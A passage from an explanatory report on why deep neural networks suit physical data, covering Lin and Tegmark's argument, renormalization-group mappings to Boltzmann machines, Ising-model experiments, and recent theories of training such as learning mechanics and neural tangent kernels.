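The same trick works for n numbers in a single hidden layer, using one neuron for each choice of signs in ±x₁ ± x₂ … ± xₙ, or 2ⁿ neurons in total. Lin and colleagues prove that no network with one hidden layer can do it with fewer. Their proof differentiates the network's output with respect to every subset of the inputs. Each subset gives a row of numbers with one entry per neuron. The 2ⁿ rows are linearly independent, so each must have at least 2ⁿ entries.

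To multiply 32 numbers, a deep network can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 31 multiplications, or 124 neurons in five layers. A network with a single hidden layer needs 2³² neurons, about 4.3 billion.

However, the theorem applies only when the inputs are continuous and a network of fixed size must be able to reach any accuracy. If a fixed error is acceptable, far fewer neurons can be enough. For example, the product of 32 numbers no larger than 1/2 in absolute value is itself at most 2⁻³² in absolute value, so a network that always outputs zero is right to within a billionth. Ising spins are discrete, and the product of n spins depends only on how many of them point down. A single layer of about n step-like neurons can compute this product. The exponential saving therefore doesn't explain why deep networks do well on Ising configurations,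 though it may matter for fields with continuous values.

Depth can help even without non-linear functions. The Fourier transform of a million numbers is a single matrix with 10¹² entries, but the fast Fourier transform splits it into about 20 sparse matrices with roughly 40 million non-zero entries in total. However, Lin and colleagues cite experiments on image classification in which deeper networks were not always better.

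Tomaso Poggio and co-workers studied a broader class of functions, those built as a tree of two-variable functions, such as f(g(x₁, x₂), h(x₃, x₄)). For functions of n inputs with bounded first derivatives, they estimate that reaching an error ε takes about ε⁻ⁿ neurons with one hidden layer, and about (n − 1)ε⁻² with a deep network that has the same tree structure. With eight inputs and an error of 0.1, the estimates are 100 million neurons and 700 neurons, ignoring constant factors.

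Lin and colleagues argue that physical data have this structure because nature produces them in steps. In cosmology, for example, about ten parameters fix the strength of density fluctuations at each scale (about 10⁴ numbers). These strengths determine the pattern of the microwave background (10⁸), which combines with radio noise from our galaxy to form sky maps (10⁹). A satellite then records the maps as a stream of measurements (10¹²). Each step depends only on the one before. Lin and colleagues prove that the best possible inference can therefore run backwards one step at a time, because the best summary of the data for each step can be computed from the best summary for the step after it. A deep network with a few layers for each step could imitate this process.

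### Learning local and compositional functions

A function that is easy to express may still take too many examples to learn. If all we know about a function of d inputs is that it doesn't change too abruptly, the error typically falls no faster than P^(−1/d), where P is the number of examples. Halving the error then takes at least 2ᵈ times as many examples. This is infeasible for d = 1,600, a problem learning theorists call the curse of dimensionality.

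*The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a doctoral thesis (Favero, 2025), studies how locality and compositionality lift the curse of dimensionality. It shows that convolutional networks in the limit of infinite width, where training is mathematically tractable, escape the curse if the target function is local, because they adapt to its spatial scale. If only patches of nine sites mattered in the example above, halving the error would take 2⁹ = 512 times as many examples, whatever the size of the lattice.

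To study compositional data, Favero examined how diffusion models learn artificial grammars. Diffusion models generate data by removing noise in many small steps, and the grammars use a few rules to expand each symbol into smaller ones, level by level. The number of examples needed to learn such a grammar grows only as a power of the size of each example, because the model learns to assemble parts it has already seen. The theory also predicts a phase transition during generation, which Favero found in image and text models.

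These results concern learning, which Lin and colleagues did not address. They support the idea that structure in the data matters, but they cover idealised networks and artificial grammars, and do not obviously apply to lattice configurations. The energy of a magnet is a sum of local terms, so Favero's result on locality fits it well. Near a phase transition, though, physicists usually want to know how distant parts of the lattice behave together.

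### Simple laws with complicated consequences

Lin and colleagues say their paper covers what networks can express and how efficiently, not how quickly training finds the weights. The cases in this report show that training can miss a solution even when it is simple or the network can express it. The XY network was given the right layers for computing vortices, but training from random starting weights never reached the vortex solution. Newton's law of gravity is very simple, yet a transformer trained on 10 million solar systems predicted orbits accurately and forces badly.

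The Ising classifiers raise a different difficulty. The argument from simple laws explains why the energy is easy to compute, but the small fully connected networks used the magnetisation, an even simpler function that just sums the spins. The magnetisation is useful because of how the spins order at low temperature, and this ordering cannot be seen from the formula for the energy. Although that formula has only one coupling, the two-dimensional model was not solved exactly until 1944.

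Lin and colleagues themselves point out that simplicity is fragile. If we take Ising data and discard some of the spins, the distribution of the rest is in general complicated. A short calculation shows how this happens. Remove every second spin of a square lattice, like the black squares of a chessboard. Each removed spin had four neighbours a, b, c and d. With K = J/T, summing over its two values multiplies the probability of the remaining spins by

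e^(K(a+b+c+d)) + e^(−K(a+b+c+d))

Because the spins are all ±1, the logarithm of this factor is exactly a constant plus

B(ab + ac + ad + bc + bd + cd) + C abcd

where B = ln cosh(4K)/8 and C = B − ln cosh(2K)/2. At the critical temperature B is (ln 3)/8 ≈ 0.137 and C is about −0.036. The original law had a single coupling between nearest neighbours. The remaining spins also interact with their next-nearest neighbours and in groups of four, and removing half of them again adds still more kinds of interaction.

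So a network that sees only part of a system, or a processed version of it, may have to learn a much more complicated law than the textbook one. Lin and colleagues also warn that even when the true energy function is a low-order polynomial, a trained network's weights may not show this, because the data are limited and the training is imperfect.

### The renormalization group

Physicists deliberately remove variables this way. In one step of the renormalization group, they replace the spins with a smaller number of new ones, work out the law the new spins obey, and rescale lengths so that the new lattice looks like the old one. Repeating the step shows which parts of the law matter at large scales.

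In one dimension the calculation is exact. Removing every second spin of a chain leaves another Ising chain, with a new coupling J′ given by

tanh J′ = (tanh J)²

with the temperature set to 1. Starting from J = 1, the coupling falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. However strong the coupling at the start, distant spins end up independent, which is why the chain has no phase transition.

Lin and colleagues give an example with several couplings. They describe a smooth random field φ by −ln p, the integral of

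y₀φ² + y₁(∇φ)² + y₂(∇²φ)² + …

and average over blocks of b × b pixels. The coefficient yᵢ then changes by a factor of b^(2−2i). For blocks of 8 × 8, y₀ grows 64-fold, y₁ stays the same, and y₂ shrinks to 1/64. Physicists call a growing coupling relevant and a shrinking one irrelevant. This explains universality, since systems that differ only in irrelevant couplings look alike at large scales. It also suggests how a network could get by with few numbers: if the task depends only on large-scale behaviour, nearly all the couplings drop out.

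### From block spins to a Boltzmann machine

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, proposed that some deep networks carry out such steps by themselves. Their mapping starts from a version of renormalization due to the physicist Leo Kadanoff. Call the original spins v, their energy function H(v) and the new, coarse-grained spins h. A function T(v, h) couples the two sets, and the law H′ of the new spins follows from

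e^(−H′(h)) = Σ e^(T(v,h) − H(v))

where the sum runs over all configurations v. The step is exact if

Σ e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v

where the sum now runs over h. In that case e^T is simply the probability of h given v. In practice physicists can rarely meet this condition. They give T some adjustable parameters and choose them so that the free energy, −ln Σ e^(−H), changes as little as possible.

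The network in the mapping is the restricted Boltzmann machine, which early neural quantum states also used. It has visible spins v, which hold the data, and hidden spins h. Weights connect visible spins to hidden ones but never two spins of the same kind. It assigns to each pair of configurations a probability proportional to e^(−E(v,h)), with

E(v, h) = −Σ wᵢⱼvᵢhⱼ − Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ cᵢvᵢ

Training requires no labels. It adjusts w, b and c until the distribution of the visible spins, summed over h, nearly matches that of the data. The first machine's hidden spins can then serve as data for a second machine, and stacking several machines this way gives a deep network.

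The mapping itself is one line:

T(v, h) = −E(v, h) + H(v)

Substituting this into Kadanoff's formula cancels H(v), so the coarse-grained spins have the same distribution as the Boltzmann machine's hidden spins. The condition for an exact step becomes Σ e^(−E(v,h)) = e^(−H(v)), which means the machine reproduces the data perfectly.

In the smallest case, two visible spins agree e^(2K) times as often as they disagree, and one hidden spin is joined to both with weight w. Summing over the hidden spin gives 2 cosh 2w if the visible spins agree and 2 if they don't, so the machine reproduces their ratio exactly when cosh 2w = e^(2K). At the Ising model's critical coupling, K ≈ 0.441, this gives w ≈ 0.76. The hidden spin then acts as a slightly noisy summary of its block, pointing up with a probability of 95.5% if both visible spins point up, and up or down equally often if they disagree.

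### The dispute over the mapping

Lin and Tegmark rejected the mapping in the first version of their paper on simple laws, in 2016. They objected that a step can preserve the free energy without preserving the distribution of the original spins, and they constructed a counterexample. A system with two states, weighted 3 and 1, also shows this. If a faulty step multiplies the first weight by 1/3 and the second by 3, the total is still 4, so the free energy is unchanged, but the probabilities of the two states have swapped.

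Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* that they entirely agreed and had never claimed otherwise. The mapping requires Σ e^T to equal 1 for every v, which is a much stronger condition than an unchanged free energy. Both the faulty step above and Lin and Tegmark's counterexample violate it. Schwab and Mehta admitted that a typo in their paper, which presented the two conditions as equivalent, may have caused the misunderstanding. They were right on this point, and the 2017 version of Lin and Tegmark's paper doesn't include the counterexample.

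A better objection is that renormalization keeps the large-scale features because the physicist has decided to keep them. This makes it a way to extract features for supervised learning, where someone specifies what to predict. Lin and colleagues give the example of touching a hot liquid. Its temperature is nearly all we need to predict a burn, but without a prediction to make, we have no reason to prefer temperature to any other summary of the liquid's 10²³ particles. A Boltzmann machine trained without labels has no specified quantity to predict. Lin and colleagues allow one exception, a method for quantum wave functions called MERA, whose special structure makes unsupervised fitting produce a renormalization flow.

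de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2020), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, found a related gap in the algebra. Suppose we choose the hidden spins by tossing coins, without looking at the visible ones. The probabilities of the coin tosses add up to 1 for every v, so the condition for an exact step holds, although the hidden spins contain no information at all about the system. De Mello Koch and colleagues constructed a distribution of this kind that satisfies all the equations of the mapping. An actual restricted Boltzmann machine could not use it on Ising data, because without connections to hidden spins its visible spins would be independent of one another. Still, Mehta and Schwab state that their correspondence doesn't depend on the form of E, and in that generality the equations do not single out coarse-graining.

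The mapping is therefore correct algebra but a weak explanation. It restates "this machine models the data perfectly" in terms of renormalization. Only experiments can settle whether the hidden spins of a trained machine resemble block spins.

### Blocks that nobody built in

Mehta and Schwab ran the first such experiment. They trained a stack of Boltzmann machines with 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 spins on 40 × 40 Ising configurations slightly above the critical temperature. After training, each hidden spin depended on a compact patch of the lattice, even though the network had no built-in information about which sites were neighbours. The patches grew from layer to layer, as they would under block averaging. The 25 spins in the top layer were enough to reconstruct the rough outline of a configuration.

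This is suggestive, but the training included a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and Mehta and Schwab chose its strength so that hidden spins could not connect to everything. When a hidden spin can have only a few connections, the most useful ones are to spins that vary together, which in a magnet are neighbours. Compact patches might therefore appear in any description of the data that is limited to few connections.

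Taylor (2023) repeated the experiment in an undergraduate thesis, *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, with 64 × 64 lattices at eight temperatures and the same kind of penalty. The patches appeared again, at about the right size. In the first layer they contained slightly fewer than eight spins, which Taylor interprets as one block of four for positive weights and another for negative weights. The patches were less compact in the higher layers, where only about half of those in the second layer and a quarter of those in the third were clearly local.

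Taylor then tested quantitatively whether each layer performs a renormalization step. If it does, the layer's hidden spins should still behave like an Ising magnet, with a correlation length that grows near the transition with the exponent ν = 1.

| Layer | ν, hidden spins | ν, block averaging | ν, direct simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (32 × 32) | 1.17 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| 2 (16 × 16) | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.45 |
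| 3 (8 × 8) | 0 | 0.97 | 1.93 |

The first layer looks good in the table, but its data points lay well off the fitted curve. In the third layer, the correlation length was close to zero at every temperature. The mismatch is partly due to small lattices, since even direct simulation was far from the exact value at 8 × 8 (last column). Taylor concludes that the qualitative resemblance is strong, but that there is not enough evidence for a quantitative match.

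### Which correlations matched

De Mello Koch and colleagues used a sharper test. At the critical temperature, the correlation between two spins falls with distance r as r^(−1/4), and the correlation between local energies at two places falls as r^(−2). From r = 1 to r = 4, the spin correlation drops by only 29%, while the energy correlation drops by 94%. Spin correlations therefore test the large-scale pattern and energy correlations the finer detail.

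They trained one Boltzmann machine, with 100 visible and 81 hidden spins, on 1.2 million configurations from 60 temperatures. Then they passed configurations back and forth between the two layers many times. Earlier studies had found that this drives any starting configuration towards the critical temperature, whereas renormalization drives a magnet away from it.

The spin correlations of the resulting configurations matched the theory, and flows just below and just above the critical temperature gave exponents on either side of the exact value. The energy correlations did not match, and their estimated exponent did not converge however long the flow ran. Ordinary simulations on the same 10 × 10 lattice gave 1.02 ± 0.04 for half this exponent, where the exact value is 1, so the mismatch was not due to the small lattice.

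In another experiment, de Mello Koch and colleagues compared a stack of two machines with two steps of block averaging. Plots of how each hidden spin correlates with the visible ones showed bright local patches in both cases. The patches faded with distance at a similar rate, apart from a constant offset that the researchers could not explain. Some hidden spins in the stack had more than one patch.

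The clearest mismatch was in temperature, which a separate network estimated from each layer's output. Under block averaging, the estimate roughly doubled at every step, from about 2.3 to 4.8 to 11. In a stack of three machines that received configurations at or below the critical temperature, the estimate jumped at the start and then stayed the same. When the input was warmer, at T = 2.7, the estimate fell between the second and third layers.

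The rule they use is rough. By finite-size scaling, it is the distance from the critical temperature that doubles when the lattice halves, so a magnet exactly at the transition should stay there. But a temperature that starts above the transition and then falls contradicts both versions of the rule. Stacked Boltzmann machines therefore coarse-grain Ising data in a loose sense, but their layers are not successive steps of one renormalization flow. All these tests also used Boltzmann machines trained without labels, so they provide little evidence about the convolutional networks and transformers that physicists mostly use now.

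### Renormalizing the network

More recent work applies renormalization to the trained network instead of looking for it inside. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, treat the function that a network has learned as a fluctuating field, because noise in training makes it come out slightly different each time. For an extremely wide network the fluctuations are Gaussian, and the field splits into independent patterns numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The network learns each pattern in the target only in part, by a fraction

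λₖ/(λₖ + κ/P)

where P is the number of training examples, κ is the noise level, and λₖ measures how readily the network produces the pattern. For many real data sets λₖ falls as a power of k, say k^(−1−α). With α = 1 and P/κ = 10,000, the network learns 99% of pattern 10, half of pattern 100 and 1% of pattern 1,000. Four times as much data moves the halfway point from 100 to 200.

If the target's patterns also shrink as a power of k, the unlearned remainder shrinks as a power of P. Practitioners see such scaling laws in real networks, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues trace them to this self-similar structure. Their renormalization step removes the patterns with the highest k, which the network has barely learned, and rescales k to restore the original range. They then add a small interaction between the patterns, to represent a finite width or a different loss function, and follow how that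 interaction changes.

For the networks they study, the interaction matters less as P grows. With enough data, networks that differ in such details approach the same Gaussian behaviour, a form of universality. This could help explain why the same few designs succeed on unrelated problems, though the calculation covers only networks close to the Gaussian limit. The approach also suggests that a small network trained on little data can stand in for a larger problem if both lie on the same flow, which would help in choosing training settings with less computation.

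The physics has to be adapted. In a magnet each spin interacts with its neighbours, but here every pattern interacts with every other, and the patterns are discrete. The exponent physicists usually use to tell whether a coupling is relevant is then no longer well defined, so Peraza Coppola and colleagues replace it with a range of scales. They also acknowledge the more basic problem that "scale", which on a lattice is distance, has no agreed definition for data or for networks.

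A February 2026 proposal for scale-aware interpretability applies this line of thought to AI safety, with the goal of worst-case guarantees for AI systems. Such a guarantee would have to hold for every input, and renormalization is better suited to averages. It shows that large-scale averages hardly depend on small-scale detail, but a network's answer for a particular input may depend entirely on that detail. The best possible classifier for telling Ising configurations at T = 0.05 from those at T = 10 changes its answer when a single spin out of 3,600 reverses, and block averaging would erase that spin. A guarantee would need a limit, valid on every input, on how much the discarded detail can change the output.

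## A general theory of training: how much it covers

Simple laws and coarse-graining may explain why a small network can be enough for physical data, but they don't explain what training does to the network. In a paper published in April 2026 and revised that November, Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging. It would predict coarse statistics, such as how fast the loss falls, how the weights move and how much the internal activations change, rather than trace the computation of any particular network.

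They base their case on five bodies of work:

1. Simplified networks whose training theorists can solve exactly.
2. Limits, such as infinite width, in which complicated networks become simple.
3. Empirical laws for aggregate quantities. The loss of large networks, for example, falls as a power of the amount of data, the network's size and the computation used.
4. Rules for hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training.
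5. Behaviour that many different networks share.

One empirical law concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. During training with a fixed learning rate (step size) η, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss becomes unstable above this same value. If the loss is cw²/2, the sharpness is c, and each step multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. The factor is −0.9 when c = 19, so w converges to 0, but it is −1.1 when c = 21, so each step overshoots further than the last.

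The main practical success is in setting hyperparameters. The best learning rate normally changes with a network's width, so settings tuned on a small network fail on a large one. A method called maximal update parametrisation rescales the learning rates and starting weights so that the best settings hardly change with width. In *learning mechanics*, an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Simon compares tuning a small network first to testing a small model of a bridge before building the real one.

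As an example of shared behaviour, Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. Different networks often have similar representations too, but how similar they look depends on how similarity is measured.

### Strong directions first

The best-known solvable model is the deep linear network, an ordinary network without the non-linear function σ. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved the case of one hidden layer, where the output is y = W₂W₁x. The hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can express, but it changes how the network learns.

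Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. The relation between inputs and correct outputs then splits into independent directions. Each direction pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its strength s measures how strongly the two vary together. The network handles a direction with two numbers, a for the path into the hidden layer and b for the path out of it, and has learned the direction once ab = s. Gradient descent with small steps changes them according to

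da/dt = b(s − ab),  db/dt = a(s − ab)

where the learning rate sets the unit of time. Each number changes at a rate proportional to the other, so almost nothing happens while both are small. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The solution, for a starting value u₀, is

u(t) = s e^(2st)/(e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

Suppose the data have two directions, with strengths 4 and 1, and both start at u₀ = 0.001:

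| Time | Strong direction (target 4) | Weak direction (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 |

At time 2, the network has learned the strong direction completely and only 5% of the weak one. Without a hidden layer, the equation would be du/dt = s − u, and both directions would be half learned at t = 0.69. With a hidden layer, the time to learn a direction is inversely proportional to its strength, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the hidden layer has only n neurons, the network learns only the n strongest directions.

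The exact solution requires specially chosen starting weights, but Saxe and colleagues found that it also approximates training from small random weights. A non-linear network followed similar curves on the same task, though they warn that the similarity probably depends on the task. Simon and colleagues cite later studies in which ordinary networks also learned simpler functions first. Smaller starting weights and an L2 penalty both strengthen the bias toward a few strong directions.

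### When the network becomes infinitely wide

A different simplification keeps the non-linear function σ but assumes that the weights barely move. The output then changes almost in proportion to the changes in the weights, and training depends on a single function of two inputs, the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ)(∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ)

Here f is the network's output, and the sum runs over all weights and biases θᵢ. The kernel measures how much a training step on the example x′ changes the output for x. For a squared loss, the output for any x changes at a rate proportional to the sum of the current training errors, each weighted by the kernel between its training example and x.

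In general the kernel changes during training, but in the standard infinite-width limit it stays fixed, and theorists can calculate it before training begins. Suppose a hidden layer has N = 10,000 neurons and the output adds up their signals with weights of about 1/√N, or 0.01. If each neuron's signal changes by 0.01, that change adds only 0.0001 to the output, but 10,000 such changes in the same direction add up to 1, so the output changes substantially although each neuron hardly changes.

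This makes the network solvable. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), researchers have used the kernel to prove that training converges and to predict how fast. But training barely changes the hidden activations for any given input. *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (2024) includes the complaint that such a network only interpolates between its training examples, which "isn't 'learning' in the usual" sense. The theory also tends to overestimate how many examples real networks need.

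For physical data, this leaves out the main subject of interest. In an Ising classifier of this kind, the first-layer weights would stay practically random. Even if the classifier worked well, no neuron would learn to weight all the sites equally, as neurons in Kim and Kim's networks did. Examining the activations would reveal only what was there before training.

Theorists can avoid this by scaling the output weights as 1/N instead of 1/√N. Each neuron in the example then has an output weight of 0.0001, so its signal must change by about 1 to have the same effect, and the hidden features change during training. Simon and colleagues call this regime "rich" and the earlier one "lazy", and a network of ordinary size can show both. In an experiment first done by Chizat and co-workers, a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied its output by 0.1,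 its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved.

### Networks as field theories

Physicists have also applied quantum field theory to networks. The output of an infinitely wide network with random weights follows a Gaussian distribution, like a field without interactions. At finite width N, corrections in powers of 1/N act as interactions. Some researchers use this correspondence to design networks whose outputs reproduce a known theory, such as φ⁴ theory, while others look for a field theory that describes the hidden layers of a given network.

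Jefferson and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Deep neural networks as lattice gauge theories*, take the second approach. They start from the freedom to renumber the neurons in a layer without changing what the network computes. If P renumbers the neurons of layer ℓ and Q those of the layer before, the weight matrix between them becomes

W → P W Qᵀ

where ᵀ denotes the transpose, which reverses the renumbering. A link matrix in SU(2) gauge theory transforms in the same way. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan therefore treat each layer as one lattice site and each weight matrix as the gauge field on the link between two sites. This lattice has only one dimension, so it has no plaquettes, and nothing in the theory governs how the weights evolve.

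They calculate how the variance of the activations passes from layer to layer, including corrections from random fluctuations. A preliminary analysis suggests that correlations between two layers are of order 1/N and correlations among three layers are of order 1/N².

The lattice in this theory is the network's stack of layers rather than a grid of spins. The same equations would describe a random network that receives photographs, because the data enter only as the first layer's input values. The theory applies methods from physics to networks, but it does not explain what a network learns from physical data.

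It also covers only networks before training. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan expect that training would add a time dimension, which would introduce plaquettes, but they leave this and all tests on real networks to future work. To respect the symmetry, they had to add a term to the usual formula for a layer. They leave open whether the modified formula describes an ordinary network or one with extra connections that bypass σ.

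### What the theory lacks

Of the ten open problems that Simon and colleagues list, the most important for physical data is how to describe natural data. Networks succeed because they exploit structure in their data, so a theory of training has to include that structure. Often a few statistics of the data seem to determine what a network learns, but nobody knows in general which ones do, or whether that changes during training.

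Theorists also have no agreed formal definition of "feature". They agree that, at a minimum, learning features must change the hidden activations for a given input. This criterion separates the lazy regime from the rich one, but does not identify the features in a trained network.

The solvable models are also limited. Deep linear networks have non-linear training dynamics but can only compute linear functions of the data, while the tangent kernel allows non-linear functions but has linear training dynamics. Theorists have solved special cases in which both the function and the training dynamics are non-linear, but they have no general framework. No theory can reliably predict the exponents in the scaling laws across realistic settings, either.

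Simon and colleagues see learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability, the study of trained networks' internal mechanisms, as its biology. They consider interpretability still largely qualitative, but concede that their own approach is too low-level to determine what a representation means. They hope that a theory will show when common assumptions of interpretability hold, such as that features are directions in activation space and that only a few are active at a time. The sparse autoencoders used on Walrus, GraphCast and PolarBERT rely on both assumptions. Interpretability research also supplies concrete findings that a theory should explain.

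### Has theory changed since 2016?

In 2026 a reviewer on the forum LessWrong discussed the paper in a series of posts. One of them, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, describes how an earlier approach failed. Until 2016, many theorists tried to guarantee good predictions on new data by showing that the functions a network can learn are simple enough. Then Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks could also learn random labels. On one common set of images, this took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as learning the true labels. On the larger ImageNet collection, a network memorised 95.2% of random labels. The same network and training method can therefore either generalise or memorise, so a guarantee that ignores the data cannot explain why networks generalise.

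*Quick Paper Review* finds a stronger case that some theory is possible than that it would be useful. It argues that most of the work explains facts that were already known, and that simple models or experiments could have produced the rules for hyperparameters. It does not accept sophisticated mathematics as a sign of progress, because theorists already had that in 2016. It also notes that learning mechanics does not even aim to recover the algorithm inside a particular network.

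A commenter defended current theory by comparing it to physics before the Second World War, when physicists understood the hydrogen atom well but many real materials poorly. In reply, the reviewer pointed out that physicists of the 1930s already knew what the sun was made of and roughly where its energy came from. Deep learning theory has scaling laws and some useful limits, but it explains little about how training produces capable networks.

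A few days after the first review, the reviewer took back some of the criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had read more about the infinite-width limits in which features do change, and found that the rules for hyperparameters rest on years of cumulative work whose predictions held up in practice. The reviewer still thinks nobody has explained why overparameterised networks generalise or which features they learn.

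Simon and colleagues had answered similar objections in the paper. They argue that deep learning's practical success is recent, so researchers now have many more phenomena to study and can test ideas quickly. They add that established sciences also took decades to develop. They accept that a theory of large language models is a long way off, but think that theories of individual parts can be useful before then.

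The newer results seem different in kind from those of 2016, whose guarantees were practically uninformative about real networks. An engineer can now check whether a learning rate chosen on a narrow network also works on a wide one. But this is progress on how to train networks, and a physicist can learn little from it about what a trained network represents.

### Does a theory have to start from the data?

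Another commenter on *Quick Paper Review* suggested that if sophisticated theories of training are of so little use for the largest models, the complexity may lie in the data. The commenter cited the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method can generalise on completely arbitrary data, and concluded that success must come from structure that the training data share with the new task. Writing code in Ruby is obviously more like writing code in Python than like designing a jet turbine, but no current theory lets us derive this similarity from the tasks themselves.

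The reviewer replied that the same theorems show that the learner matters too, since a rock cannot generalise however much data it gets. Simon and colleagues also think that we need both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it.

The Ising classifiers support this answer. Kim and Kim trained networks with the same design on the same data, and changing only the L2 penalty changed the networks' weights and how well they transferred to triangular lattices. Even a perfect theory of the data could not have predicted these differences on its own.

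### What it predicts for lattice data

For lattice configurations, physicists have a theory of the data. It determines the best possible classifier, but we also need a theory of training to predict what a real network learns.

For a linear autoencoder, the equations of Saxe and colleagues give a definite answer. The correct output is now the input itself, and neighbouring spins are correlated, so the equation becomes

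du/dt = 2vu(1 − u)

where v is the variance of a pattern across the data. The target for u is now 1 for every pattern, and the learning time is proportional to 1/v. On a square lattice whose opposite edges join, the patterns are waves. The longest is the uniform pattern, whose size is the magnetisation. At the critical temperature, its variance is about 33 times that of the next-longest waves. For shorter waves, the variance falls by a factor of roughly 3.4 each time the wavelength halves.

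A linear autoencoder should therefore learn the magnetisation long before anything else, and then gradually learn finer detail. With a single hidden neuron, it should learn only the magnetisation. The energy depends on whether neighbouring spins point the same way, so the network should get it right only later, once it reproduces the short waves.

The non-linear autoencoders of Weinmann and Klopotek learned the two quantities in this order. The agreement is encouraging but only qualitative. The solution, which covers one hidden layer and very small steps, does not explain why some of their deep networks stalled.

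*Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) compares a solvable theory with simulated training on two-dimensional Ising configurations of 2,025 spins each, drawn from the ordered phase at T = 1.8. During training, the strongest direction in the weights aligned with the leading pattern in the data. Onsager's formula implies that the uniform pattern accounts for about 92% of the variance at this temperature if positive and negative magnetisations are equally common, so this machine too should learn the magnetisation first.

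Training a network to classify phases is harder to predict. Reversing every spin gives an equally probable configuration with the same label, so no single spin correlates with the label. Every direction therefore has strength zero, and a deep linear network would learn nothing about the phases. To tell the phases apart, a network must compute a non-linear function of the spins, such as the size of the magnetisation or the energy.

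Some solvable non-linear models come closer. In a single-index model, the correct answer depends on one weighted sum of the inputs, and the network has to find the weights. A label that depends only on the magnetisation has this form. But theorists usually assume Gaussian inputs in these models, whereas spins near the transition are discrete and strongly correlated. A label that depends on the energy does not have this form, because the energy is a sum of products of spins.

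In the theory, an L2 penalty favors a few strong directions. This fits Kim and Kim's networks, since a first layer with uniform weights uses only one direction. But the theory does not give the penalty strength at which this structure should break down.

The theory also does not yet predict whether a network will use the magnetisation or the energy. Large starting weights tend to push a network towards the lazy regime, yet the networks of Manning-Coe and colleagues classified by energy whether or not their starting weights were large. Knowing whether training is lazy or rich is therefore not enough to predict which quantity a network learns. A stricter test of the theory would be to calculate the penalty strength at which Kim and Kim's network should lose its uniform weights, using only the Boltzmann distribution and the training settings, before training the network.
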